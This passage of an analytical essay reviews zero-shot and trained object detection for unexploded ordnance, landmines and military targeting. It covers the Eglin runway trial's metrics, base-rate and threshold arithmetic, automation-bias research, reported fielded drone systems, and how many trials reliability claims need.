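Here cᵢ is the confidence of detection i, (xᵢ, yᵢ) is its centre, and aᵢ and bᵢ are proportional to the width and height of its box. If ten detections of a real object, each with a confidence of 0.3, fall on the same point, the heatmap reaches 3.0 there. The object then stands out more clearly than a single false alarm with a confidence of 0.8, which reaches only 0.8.

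A paint mark that resembles a shell in every frame would also reach 3.0. Places the drone photographed more often can look brighter for that reason alone, unless the program divides by the number of views. The researchers show a mosaic of 100 frames but do not measure whether the map improved detection.

### The trial

The US Office of Naval Research's *Automated Target Recognition for Rapid Area Detection* (2024) invited companies to submit systems for finding unexploded ordnance on airfields. The Office wanted a system that could detect objects ranging in size from a golf ball to a 155 mm shell, with few false alarms, and preferred one that could also learn to recognise craters and debris. Entrants received labelled images of the targets in advance, and the schedule set aside a week in March 2024 for the first tests.

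The tests took place at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Drones flew 8 to 10 m above a flat airstrip and filmed it with ordinary colour cameras. The organisers scattered munitions on the otherwise empty surface and changed the layout for each run. Palladino and colleagues analysed 21 layouts containing 410 objects of six types.

They used the detector built by Kaul and colleagues, without training it on the munitions. For each type, they wrote a few descriptions and could add example images. They attribute the main results to the text descriptions, so the trial does not show how much the images would have added. Recognition from text alone was zero-shot, but the team knew which six types to expect, and they do not say whether they used the labelled images to improve the descriptions.

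### How the trial measured success

The Office of Naval Research defined three measures:

- *Probability of detection* is the number of munitions detected divided by the number present. Any munition label counts, even the wrong one.
- *False-alarm density* is the number of false detections divided by the area searched.
- *Probability of correct classification* is the number of munitions given the right label divided by the number detected.

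Suppose a runway of 5,000 m² has 20 munitions. The system detects 16 of them, classifies 12 of those correctly, and raises 25 false alarms. The probability of detection is 16/20, or 0.80. The probability of correct classification is 12/16, or 0.75, and the false-alarm density is 5 per 1,000 m². Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.60, the share of all munitions that the system both detects and classifies correctly.

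The probability of detection is a useful measure for a team that will inspect every marked spot. The probability of correct classification excludes objects without a bounding box. Even a low false-alarm density means many false alarms over a large airfield.

### Results by type

The table gives results at a confidence threshold of 0.1. Its recall figures count an object only if the system named it correctly.

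| Type | Features in the descriptions | Objects | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 155 mm shell | Bullet-shaped, olive to brown | 36 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| BLU-26 | Small and round, like a small rock | 100 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| BLU-63 | Silver, like a baseball | 19 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| BLU-97 | Like a blue or yellow beer can, with cloth at one end | 59 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
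| PTAB-2.5KO | Brown or silver tube with long fins | 95 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Rockeye | Orange or blue cylinder with small fins | 101 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Weighted average | | 410 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The system identified the round bombs best, probably because their shape sets them apart from the other types. It named only about 10 of the 36 shells correctly and often labelled the others as PTAB-2.5KO or Rockeye, which are also cylindrical. Palladino and colleagues explain that a shell has few visible features to describe beyond its shape and colour. The system also confused the three types that have tails. It labelled about 83 objects "BLU-97", but only about 35 of them were BLU-97s.

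An overall F1 of 0.69 is impressive for a detector that had no training on these munitions. The scores for individual types are less certain. With 36 shells, the 95% interval for a recall of 0.28 runs from about 0.16 to 0.44. The true uncertainty may be larger, because the organisers probably moved the same few shells from one layout to the next.

Combining frames helped much less than it had in ordinary video. Building tubelets and averaging their scores improved detection slightly, but linking tubelets across gaps did not help. Removing short tubelets slightly reduced false alarms but also lowered the highest probability of detection, so the researchers decided against it.

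They do not explain the small gains, but the type of video may be the reason. Belhassen and colleagues were correcting occasional bad frames, such as one in which motion blur made their detector label a bird as a zebra. On the runway, the drone filmed each munition from above in frame after frame. If the description of a shell also fits a Rockeye, the detector will tend to make the same mistake in every frame, and the average will be wrong too.

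### What a recall of 0.68 means for clearance

A recall of 0.68 means that the system failed to name about 131 of the 410 objects correctly. A clearance team would need to know how many of those the system missed altogether and how many it found but mislabelled. The table does not list these two counts, but its averages give some indication of them.

The simple average of the six precision values is 0.77, but the paper gives 0.66, which is their sum divided by seven. The averages for recall and F1 also fit only if there is a seventh class. That class is probably "missed", with zero for all three scores. The total remains 410, so the table appears to cover only real munitions and leave out false alarms on bare runway.

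If this reading is right, dividing the number of correct labels for each type by its precision gives the number of munitions that received that label. The six results add up to about 393. The system would then have detected about 96% of the munitions, mislabeled roughly 115 of them and missed about 17.

A wrong name is usually less dangerous than a miss, because the team still knows that something is there. They would have to confirm the type, though, because it can affect how they deal with the object. The 17 missed munitions average about 0.8 per layout. If the misses were spread at random, the system would find every munition on only about 44% of the layouts. The Office of Naval Research expects hundreds to thousands of munitions to remain after a single engagement, and a 4% miss rate would leave about 40 of every 1,000 unmarked.

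On this reading, the shell's precision of 1.00 means only that the system never called another munition a shell. It could still have mistaken a stain or a patch of bare runway for one. Such false alarms may have been common, since the threshold of 0.1 is low, but the table does not give their number.

### Two figures to check

Palladino and colleagues report a "weighted AP" of 0.75. This is the weighted average of the precision column at one threshold, not average precision as readers may assume, so it is not comparable with average precision figures from other studies.

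The paper also gives the width of the runway segments as "140 feet (35 m)", but 140 feet is 42.7 m. With a length of 122 m, the area is about 5,200 m² if the figure in feet is right and 4,270 m² if the figure in metres is. The researchers used 4,270 m², so if the larger area is correct, the true false-alarm densities are about 18% lower than reported.

The reported densities are also too high because the researchers counted a false alarm twice when the drone passed over it twice. They planned to correct this by using the mosaic to line up the passes. Neither problem affects the table of results by type.

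### What an empty runway leaves untested

The call for entries was for systems that work on cluttered airfields, but the test runway was empty apart from the munitions. A damaged airfield would also have stones, broken concrete, litter and metal fragments on it, and several of the descriptions could fit these. "Similar to a small rock" can pick out a BLU-26 when there are no rocks, and a blue or yellow drinks can partly matches the description of a BLU-97. The trial's false-alarm results are therefore weak evidence of how the detector would perform on a cluttered site.

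Editing the descriptions might help, but the later Draper study by Kim and colleagues found that sensible additions can also make detection worse. The trial did not test munitions that were in grass or soil, or partly buried. It covered one site in one week, so it provides little evidence about other seasons and surfaces.

A study of surface landmines shows how much a new site can matter. Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026), in *SULAND_v2*, trained 35 versions of nine kinds of detector on images from Italy, then tested them on images from Italy and the United States. The images showed inert or imitation mines of two types. Every detector had a lower average precision on the American images, at an IoU of 0.5. The table shows four of them:

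| Detector | Precision, Italy | Precision, US | Recall, Italy | Recall, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World (largest version) | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| YOLOv12 (small version) | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| RF-DETR (large version) | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

YOLOv12 had the highest average precision in Italy but missed 60% of the mines in the American images. RF-DETR did best on the American images but still missed about a third. These detectors had trained on thousands of labelled mines, so the results are not zero-shot, and a system that relies on descriptions might perform differently at a new site. The researchers chose the thresholds using Italian images, so a lower threshold might have recovered some of the missed mines. They conclude that detection from colour images can help a team decide where to look first, but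 cannot by itself justify declaring an area safe.

The study also shows that labelling errors can distort a test. The original dataset had the labels of the two mine types swapped in the American images. Correcting the swap raised the average precision of one family of detectors by about 25 points, without any change to the detectors.

Training a detector for a single munition can produce much higher scores. Harvey and LeBrun, in *Computer Vision Detection of Explosive Ordnance*, report an F1 of 0.98 for the 9N235/9N210, a cluster submunition used in Ukraine. Their detector found 2,076 examples, missed 23 and raised 63 false alarms. To train it, they photographed a real submunition about 200 times, built a three-dimensional model and generated more than 10,000 artificial images, whereas Draper needed only a few sentences per class.

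The two scores are not directly comparable, because Draper's system had to distinguish six types in drone video. Harvey and LeBrun also warn that their figures depend entirely on a test set they have not made public. Only 44 of its 2,099 examples came from social media, and many of the rest showed replicas. Palladino and colleagues do not report how the other entrants at Eglin performed, so there is no published comparison with a trained detector on the same runways.

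### Later trials

Palladino and colleagues call their software ready to deploy, a strong claim after a test on one empty runway. Draper has since extended the system to use an overhead drone to warn a person or robot on the ground about nearby hazards. It demonstrated a prototype at a US Special Operations Command event in 2024 but gave no accuracy figures. There seems to be no later trial of the ordnance system with published results.

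The British Army has tested a different approach on more varied ground. Dstl's *Drones using AI to spot explosive dangers and help keep soldiers safe*, an April 2026 press release from the UK's defence research laboratory, describes a trial of several weeks in Essex with dozens of replica mines and munitions. The team retrained its models to recognise new threats, so this was not zero-shot recognition. Dstl calls the trial a success but gives no detection or false-alarm rates. According to New Atlas' *AI-powered drones make mine clearing faster and safer*, the technical details are classified. The drones also carried thermal cameras and magnetometers, which can help detect objects that an ordinary camera cannot see.

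In the United States, Johns Hopkins APL (2026) is working with the Army and Navy on a ground robot that can find munitions on airfields and place charges to clear them. Field experiments are under way, but the laboratory has not published results.

Buried munitions need a different kind of sensor. DVIDS's *CRREL working to keep ‘people out of harm’s way’ by using drones* (2026) describes a drone that creates a magnetic field and measures how buried metal responds. The researchers use the response to estimate the object's size, shape and depth, which they say lets them tell a munition from a drinks can.

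## From alert to decision in navigation and surveillance

In the pipeline's last step, a person or a control system decides how to act on the output. A detector that is good enough for one use can be useless for another, because a late or wrong answer does far more harm in some situations than in others.

### What a two-second delay costs

A large vision-language model may take a second or more to name an object. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), a vehicle covers 30 m during a two-second delay, and only then starts to brake. If it slows at a rate b of 5 m/s², the total stopping distance is:

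v × delay + v² / 2b = 15 × 2 + 15² / 10 = 52.5 m

With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the vehicle would stop within 24 m.

The extra distance also makes recognition harder. Suppose the camera's image is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees. A pallet 1.2 m wide spans about 55 pixels at 24 m but only 25 pixels at 52.5 m. The slower system has to find the pallet at the smaller size, and detectors are worst at finding small objects.

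Delays add up if the model names crops one at a time. Ten crops at two seconds each take 20 seconds, during which the vehicle travels 300 m. Processing the crops in parallel avoids this, but a small vehicle may not have the computing power.

Faster detectors may find fewer objects. In Tsourveloudis's test on aerial images, YOLO-World ran faster than OWLv2 but found far fewer objects. At the detector speeds in that test, a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s would move about 0.3 m between frames with YOLO-World and 1.8 m with OWLv2. Other images and hardware would give different figures.

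A vehicle can brake for an object without identifying it. A designer can let the detector's boxes, or a sensor that measures distance, trigger the brakes, and use the naming model for slower decisions such as choosing another route. The vehicle will then sometimes brake for a shadow or a plastic bag, which can be dangerous in heavy traffic.

When an aircraft navigates by landmarks, a wrong match does more harm than a missed landmark. If the aircraft misses one road junction, it can use the next, and its motion sensors can track its position for a short time in between. If it confuses two similar junctions 400 m apart, its estimated position jumps by 400 m, and it may then look for the next landmark in the wrong place. A system that matches landmarks should therefore reject doubtful matches, while one that looks for obstacles should usually act on doubtful detections.

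### Why most alerts are false when targets are rare

A surveillance system usually has more time, but almost everything it examines is clutter. Suppose one crop in 10,000 shows a target, the system has a recall of 90%, and it wrongly raises an alert on 1% of the other crops. In a million crops:

- 100 show a target, and the system raises an alert on 90 of them.
- 999,900 do not, and the system raises an alert on 9,999 of them.

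Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts are true, or 0.9%. The general formula, with p for the share of crops that show a target, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, is:

precision = p r / (p r + (1 − p) f)

Better recall would hardly help, because only 1.0% of alerts would be true even if the system found every target. For half of the alerts to be true, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or one false alert in every 11,000 crops without a target.

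This also shows that a single accuracy figure can be misleading, since the system classifies 99% of the crops correctly but more than 99% of its alerts are wrong.

A false positive rate of 1% may be optimistic. If the system kept 95% of targets but accepted 20.9% of everything else, as YOLO-World with negative words did in the road-scene test, only about one alert in 2,200 would be true. Clutter at a surveillance site might be easier to reject than the objects in that test, but the alerts would fall to a useful number only if it were much easier to reject.

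The workload can be heavy even at 1%. If a camera produces ten crops per second, the system raises an alert about every ten seconds. An operator who spends ten seconds on each alert has no time for anything else and finds a real target about once every 19 minutes.

Tracking can cut the number of alerts, because the system can report a parked lorry once instead of in every frame. It also merges repeated detections of real targets, so the share of alerts that are true may not rise. An operator can improve that share by telling the system to ignore a shed that keeps causing alerts, but the system will then also ignore a vehicle parked in front of the shed.

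### How the costs set the threshold

If a system's confidence p is well calibrated, it should report an object when the expected cost of staying silent is higher than the expected cost of a false alarm:

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If hitting an obstacle is 1,000 times as bad as slowing down unnecessarily, the vehicle should slow down whenever the chance of an obstacle is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If a surveillance alert triggers a patrol, and missing a target is only four times as bad as a wasted trip, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%.

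The same reasoning works with counts from a test. At thresholds of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the invented detector in the section on scoring missed six, four and two targets and raised zero, two and eight false alarms. The table gives the total cost of these errors, counting each false alarm as 1:

| Cost of one missed target | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
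| 2 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| 10 | 60 | 42 | 28 |

Each threshold is best in one row. The middle one has the highest F1, but it is best only if a missed target is between one and three times as bad as a false alarm.

The best threshold also depends on how rare the targets are. If the same ten targets were spread over 1,000 images instead of 100, and false alarms increased tenfold, the totals would be 60, 60 and 100, with a missed target still counted as 10. The lowest threshold would then go from the best choice to the worst.

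Rarity also changes what a confidence score means. Suppose a developer calibrated the system on a test set in which half the crops showed targets. A confidence of 0.8 then means odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a target. If only one crop in 10,000 shows a target in the field, the same score corresponds to odds of 4 to 9,999, or a probability of 0.04%. The screen would still display 0.8 unless the developer had corrected for the lower share of targets.

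In practice, people rarely agree on how much harm a missed target does, and that harm can change during a mission. The calculation is still useful because any threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a missed target and the harm of a false alarm, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

### When people trust the aid too much

A common response to a high false-alarm rate is to have a person check each alert. How much this helps depends on how accurately people check, and experiments have found that they sometimes accept false alarms and sometimes dismiss correct alerts.

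In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) asked 80 students to monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it responded only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action, they followed it about 65% of the time, although other instruments showed the error. Researchers call this tendency automation bias.

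Students in a simulator may be less careful than professionals, but experts make the same mistake. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main part of the experiment, the suggestion was wrong for 12 of 40 images. The table shows the average share of images that the radiologists classified correctly:

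| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. An operator checking an alert has a similar task, judging an image shown with a proposed label. Radiologists can usually take longer over an image than someone watching a live feed, and their images are sharper than a crop of a distant vehicle.

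An aid can also draw attention away from whatever it does not mark. In *Target Cuing in Visual Search* (1999), Yeh, Wickens and Seagull had people look for military targets in simulated terrain while a display marked some of them. The marks helped people find the targets they expected, but made them more likely to overlook unexpected ones. An operator who has typed "tank" into a zero-shot system could similarly notice fewer objects of other kinds.

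### When people trust the aid too little

People also ignore good aids. In three experiments reported in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task*, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) asked nearly 275 students to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain. The students tended to rely on their own judgement even when they would have done better to use the aid. They said they rated automated aids above human ones, but they were more likely to neglect the automated aid.

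The researchers' explanation is that people expect a machine to be nearly perfect, so each obvious mistake damages their trust more than a person's mistake would. If that is right, zero-shot systems are especially likely to lose operators' trust, because some of their mistakes look absurd to a person. An operator who has just seen a tank labelled "boat" may dismiss the next ten labels, including the correct ones.

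False alarms seem to do more damage than misses. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared aids prone to false alarms with aids prone to misses and found that false alarms hurt overall performance more. They made people slower to act on alerts and less willing to rely on the aid when it was silent.

An operator has good reason to be sceptical of alerts when 99% of them are false. People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even when they are trying to find them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in images resembling baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

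If the operator in the surveillance example also missed 30% of the true alerts, the operator and the system together would find 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of all targets, although the system alone had a recall of 90%. The operator's task differs from the volunteers' in that an alert shows where to look. But with one real target in every 112 alerts, the operator would see targets almost as rarely as the volunteers did.

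### Experiments with target recognition aids

Most of these experiments used students or tasks from other fields. *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* (Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson, 2017) came closer to military use by having 28 soldiers detect and identify simulated people in a virtual environment, with and without an aid that highlighted possible targets. The aid improved detection, especially at night, and the soldiers identified highlighted people more accurately than those the aid had missed.

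The aid was more likely to highlight hostile people in some conditions and friendly people in others. The soldiers adjusted how readily they called a highlighted person hostile in the right direction, but by less than the aid's bias justified. A zero-shot detector could have a similar bias without anyone knowing, because it may respond more strongly to some vehicle types than to others when prompted with the same word.

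Telling people how reliable an aid is can help them use it well. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands gave 24 participants an aid whose "unknown" response could mean a hostile, neutral or friendly person. The half who were told how reliable this response was adjusted their decisions to its reliability better than the others did. This is difficult with a zero-shot system, because nobody knows how reliable it is for a description the operator has just typed.

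*The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) combined 35 results from 20 studies and estimated that an aid with a reliability below about 70% is worse than no aid. This threshold is only a rough guide for surveillance, where an aid can classify 99% of crops correctly and nearly all of its alerts can still be false.

Adding a person to a system does not always improve it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination tended to help when people alone were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI alone was better.

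In the vehicle-matching test by Mots'oehli and Babeli, untrained people did much better on cropped images than the best model, so people should still be useful for checking the names a model gives to objects, at least when they can see the object clearly. The case for a human checker is weaker for blurred thermal or radar images, which most people find hard to interpret.

Time limits make checking harder still. Military Times' *Pentagon turns to AI targeting to help troops shoot drones* (2026) describes a request for aids that can tell small drones from birds faster than an operator can. The Pentagon wants the aids to detect targets beyond 600 m, including drones flying at 30 m/s or more, and requires a human in the loop. A drone flying at 30 m/s covers 600 m in 20 seconds, about as long as people in the vehicle-matching test typically spent on the crops they got wrong. The tasks are different,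 but someone with only a few seconds may have time to do little more than accept the label.

### Whether a written explanation helps

A vision-language model can give the operator reasons for its label, such as "eight wheels, sloping front, small turret". In principle, the operator can compare each feature with the image and reject the label if one is missing. But an explanation can also lead people to accept a wrong label.

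In an early study using the camouflaged-soldier task, *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues found that people who saw an aid make mistakes stopped trusting it, even when it was reliable, unless they had learned why it might make them. The explanation restored their trust and increased their reliance on the aid, even when that was not warranted.

Two studies from 2025 found a similar effect with language models. In one, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also supplied sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

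Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people who read a language model's usual explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's actual confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

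Both experiments used written questions, so the participants had no image to check the explanation against. In *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), Sieker, Junker and colleagues came closer to target recognition by having a model answer questions about pictures, sometimes with the colour removed from the model's copy. Explanations generally made the model seem more competent, however well it performed, although the researchers had expected them to help people notice when the model lacked colour information.

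That result matters when a model trained on colour photographs is used on thermal images. If the model describes a "green hull" in an image that records only heat, an attentive operator could catch the error, but the experiment suggests many people would not.

No published experiment seems to have tested how operators check a vision-language model's explanations of military vehicles. Such an experiment could compare labels alone with labels plus explanations, using the same mix of right and wrong labels. The share of wrong labels that operators reject would be a more useful measure than overall accuracy, which would rise if explanations simply made people accept more labels and most labels were correct.

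The order of information may also matter. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by having them decide for themselves first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least. A surveillance screen could show the crop first and reveal the model's label only after the operator has chosen one. The extra seconds would be acceptable in long-term surveillance, but probably not on a moving vehicle.

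### US Army trials

Public accounts of systems in use give much more detail about who approves a decision than about how often the recogniser is right. They also mostly describe fixed-class systems, which recognise the target types their developers trained them on.

*C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) is a first-hand account of US Army research on small drones, from the Army centre that leads the work. During an exercise at Fort Irwin in California, a drone took off, searched an area and sent back possible targets without further human action. A squad leader called the system "a game changer", but the programme's leader said it "has not yet been fielded". The article gives no figures for recall or false alarms.

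According to a summary of an October 2026 Army update in the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the centre has since tested the system with an operational unit and adapted it using the soldiers' feedback. A live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona was still to come. The Army trains the models on images of relevant targets from a range of environments, which is conventional training rather than zero-shot recognition. The summary again gives no accuracy figures.

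A separate Army project shows how much preparation this can involve. *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments* (Edwards, 2025) reports that the 4th Infantry Division spent a week training models to recognise old vehicles on a firing range as tanks. The division's commander said the system worked well on single targets and that later tests would involve several at once. If the soldiers trained and tested the models on the same vehicles, which seems likely, the result is weak evidence that the models would recognise other tanks in other places.

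Shrike, an Army app, sounds closer to a zero-shot recogniser, but it already had images of the vehicles it was used to find. Military Times' *How in-house tech and soldier tinkering is changing the Army* (2024) describes the app as having a "large-language model backbone" and says it could recognise a vehicle under camouflage netting from an exposed wheel or bumper. Soldiers had first flown a drone over the opposing side's parked vehicles to scan them. The article doesn't explain what the language model did.

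Shrike also shows how faster recognition can leave less time for a person to check the target. It proposed an artillery mission for a person to approve, and soldiers took under a minute from spotting a target to sending the mission, compared with up to 15 minutes before. Some of the earlier time presumably went on paperwork and radio calls, but some would have gone on confirming what the target was.

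### Ukraine and Russia

In August 2026, the news agency РБК-Україна (RBC-Ukraine) reported, citing Ukraine's defence ministry, that more than 200 companies in the country make drones that use AI. The ministry's online marketplace offers the armed forces 46 AI products, including target-recognition modules. The ministry wants every drone at the front to have machine vision eventually.

The ministry describes two main uses before an attack. For navigation, software compares the ground below with stored maps, so a drone can find its position by day or night without GPS. For recognition, neural networks look for enemy equipment and personnel. A drone can also lock on to a target and keep flying towards it if it loses contact with the operator.

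According to the ministry, a person makes the final decision about the target. That can be true when the operator selects the target, but nobody can correct the drone if it switches to a similar object after losing contact. The ministry does not report how often this happens.

The systems appear to depend on training data. More than 100 companies train, adjust and test their models on a secure collection of military images that covers different types of target, weather, times of day and sensors. The collection focuses mainly on intercepting targets in the air. Because they are trained this way, these too seem to be mostly fixed-class systems. The news agency's article also repeats an earlier claim that automatic recognition eliminates the possibility of error against Shahed attack drones, but offers no measurements to support it.

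The experts quoted in *Without GPS and constant communication*, a September 2026 article from UNN, another Ukrainian agency, are more cautious. They describe drones that store pictures of tanks and other vehicles and head for whatever matches best. Such a drone also needs a good rule for rejecting weak matches. The article doesn't make clear whether the drones compare images directly or use a detector trained on them.

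Irina Terekh, chief executive of the weapons maker Fire Point, told UNN that her company uses visual comparison with a map for final course corrections. She distinguished a "human in the loop", who takes part in the critical decision, from a "human on the loop", who monitors the system and can intervene. She thinks a person should make the final decision.

DefenseScoop's *How soldiers wrestled with drones in the Mojave Desert* (2026) reports that two American drone makers used the same terms for human control when asked how soldiers used their drones for targeting. The terms describe a person's role, but not how much time that person has or how often they reject a wrong label.

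According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, a small Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. It hit a wall while apparently heading for a petrol station. Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage of this drone and others believe that Russia lets AI choose the final target. Their evidence comes from one side in the war and does not establish that the drone could recognise objects it had not been trained on.

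### The Swedish demonstration

In January 2026, the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors demonstrated ALMA, a low-cost attack drone, with software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle above the other targets, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds. A person started it by pressing a button, and a pilot stood by to take over.

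People had also set limits in advance, including the area, the priorities and the type of vehicle to attack. The software chose which object to strike within those limits. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by a person.

First-hand evidence is more limited than the headlines suggest. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, a page on the company's website, confirms that the software distinguished several types of target and ranked them by the mission's requirements. Amir notes that BAE's press release does not mention the strike. Nordic Defence Sector's *How the industrial giants will scale up* describes ALMA as a concept that Bofors is still developing with start-ups, and Tom's Hardware found no procurement order or combat use.

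Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) gives more technical detail about what seems to be a different test, a flight in snow at −18 °C with a small YOLO detector trained to recognise three types of vehicle. An armoured engineering vehicle is not one of the three, which supports Tom's Hardware's view that the two tests were separate.

The detector had a delay of about 30 milliseconds. At 20 m/s, the drone would travel 0.6 m in that time, compared with 40 m during a two-second delay. This short delay is a practical reason to use a small fixed-class detector. Zero-shot systems that query a large model would struggle to match it.

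Scaleout reports that the drone located its targets to within 1 or 2 m, but gives no recall or false-alarm rate. A system could locate a civilian lorry to within a metre and still misidentify it as a radar vehicle. The company says that heavy fog "challenged" its detector, but does not give the number of errors. It also says that camouflage and new types of target would make performance worse over time. Its remedy is to retrain the model on data from the field rather than type a new description.

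One successful strike is also weak evidence of reliability. A system that works only 20% of the time could still succeed in a single demonstration, and a company has little reason to publicise a failed one.

### Whether anyone uses zero-shot recognition in the field

There seems to be no public record of a zero-shot target recogniser in operational use. The closest documented case, the Draper ordnance trial, was a test on a prepared runway. Such a recogniser could still be in use, because armed forces keep many details secret and a system described only as "AI-enabled" could contain an open-vocabulary detector.

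Most public accounts of the American, Ukrainian, Russian and Swedish systems include no accuracy figure, and none includes one that an outside organisation has checked. Scaleout's published figures come from the company itself, and Draper's researchers calculated their own system's scores. The nearest independent comparison is the European study by Liezenga and colleagues, but it tested detectors that anyone can download, not the systems that these armed forces are using or testing.

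## Testing, safety arguments and rules before fielding

Even an independently checked accuracy figure applies only to the classes, wordings and places in the test. Zero-shot systems are meant to handle others too, and Palladino and colleagues present this as the main advantage of Draper's software. A user with no technical training can define a new target just before a flight, and can search a runway for munitions one day and track vehicles the next. Engineers can also replace the underlying model when a better one appears. Any of these changes makes the fielded system different from the one that was tested.

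One example of this flexibility is a photograph of army trucks in which the software drew boxes around two medic trucks and ignored the ordinary trucks around them. The distinction could matter a great deal, because the law of war protects medical vehicles. But one photograph can't show how often the software would get this wrong, and neither can the results from Eglin, which concern munitions on a runway.

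### Keeping the fielded system close to the tested one

The most restrictive option is to have operators choose from a menu of classes that testers have already tried, with the software supplying the exact wording the testers used. This prevents an untested synonym from lowering the score, but it gives up most of the flexibility. The developer still avoids the cost of training, but the testers need images of every class, so the menu can't include a vehicle that nobody has photographed.

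Freezing the version means keeping everything that affects the output unchanged, including the detector, text encoder, naming model, prompts, thresholds and image resizing method. A team can do this with models that run on its own hardware, but a company that hosts a model may change or withdraw a version on its own schedule. Newer versions can also perform worse, as GPT-5.4 did compared with GPT-4o at naming types of military site.

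A team that updates a model has to repeat the tests and compare the results class by class. Draper's system named about 10 of the 36 artillery shells at Eglin correctly. If a new model named eight more Rockeye bombs correctly but five fewer shells, the overall score would rise slightly, while recall for shells would fall from 28% to 14%.

If users can add classes, they can check each new one before relying on it by running its description on footage from the same site that they know contains no targets. Every box the system draws is then a false alarm. An hour of footage may be enough to reveal that the description "tank" also matches the water tank by the gate. This check is useful because it needs no pictures of the target, but without them it can't show whether the system would detect one.

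### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a system has a failure rate p and testers run n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a run without failures would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, testers therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure. The number rises if some trials fail:

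| Failures seen | Upper bound on the failure rate | Trials needed to show less than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |

The Eglin trial had 410 objects, so reaching 30,000 would take about 73 trials of that size. That total would support a claim about all the munitions together. A separate claim about each of the six types would need 30,000 objects of each.

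Results for single classes are much less certain than they look, because each rests on few examples. The system correctly named 18 of the 19 BLU-63 bombs, a recall of 0.95, but the upper bound on its failure rate for that type is about 23%. The study of road conditions by Ünal and colleagues used ten images of each concept. Even if a model had recognised all ten images of hail, for example, the upper bound on its failure rate for hail would still be about 26%.

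False alarms are easier to test on large samples because most imagery contains no targets. In the previous section's surveillance example, the system would have to raise false alerts on fewer than one in 11,000 empty crops for half of its alerts to be true. Showing that takes about 33,000 independent empty crops without a false alert. A busy camera can record that many in an hour, but they won't be independent.

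### Why 30,000 frames are not 30,000 trials

Because a system tends to succeed or fail on successive frames of a video together, each extra frame adds little information. Survey statisticians use a simple approximation for this. If each video has m frames and the correlation between results in the same video is ρ, the effective number of trials is:

effective trials = total frames / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

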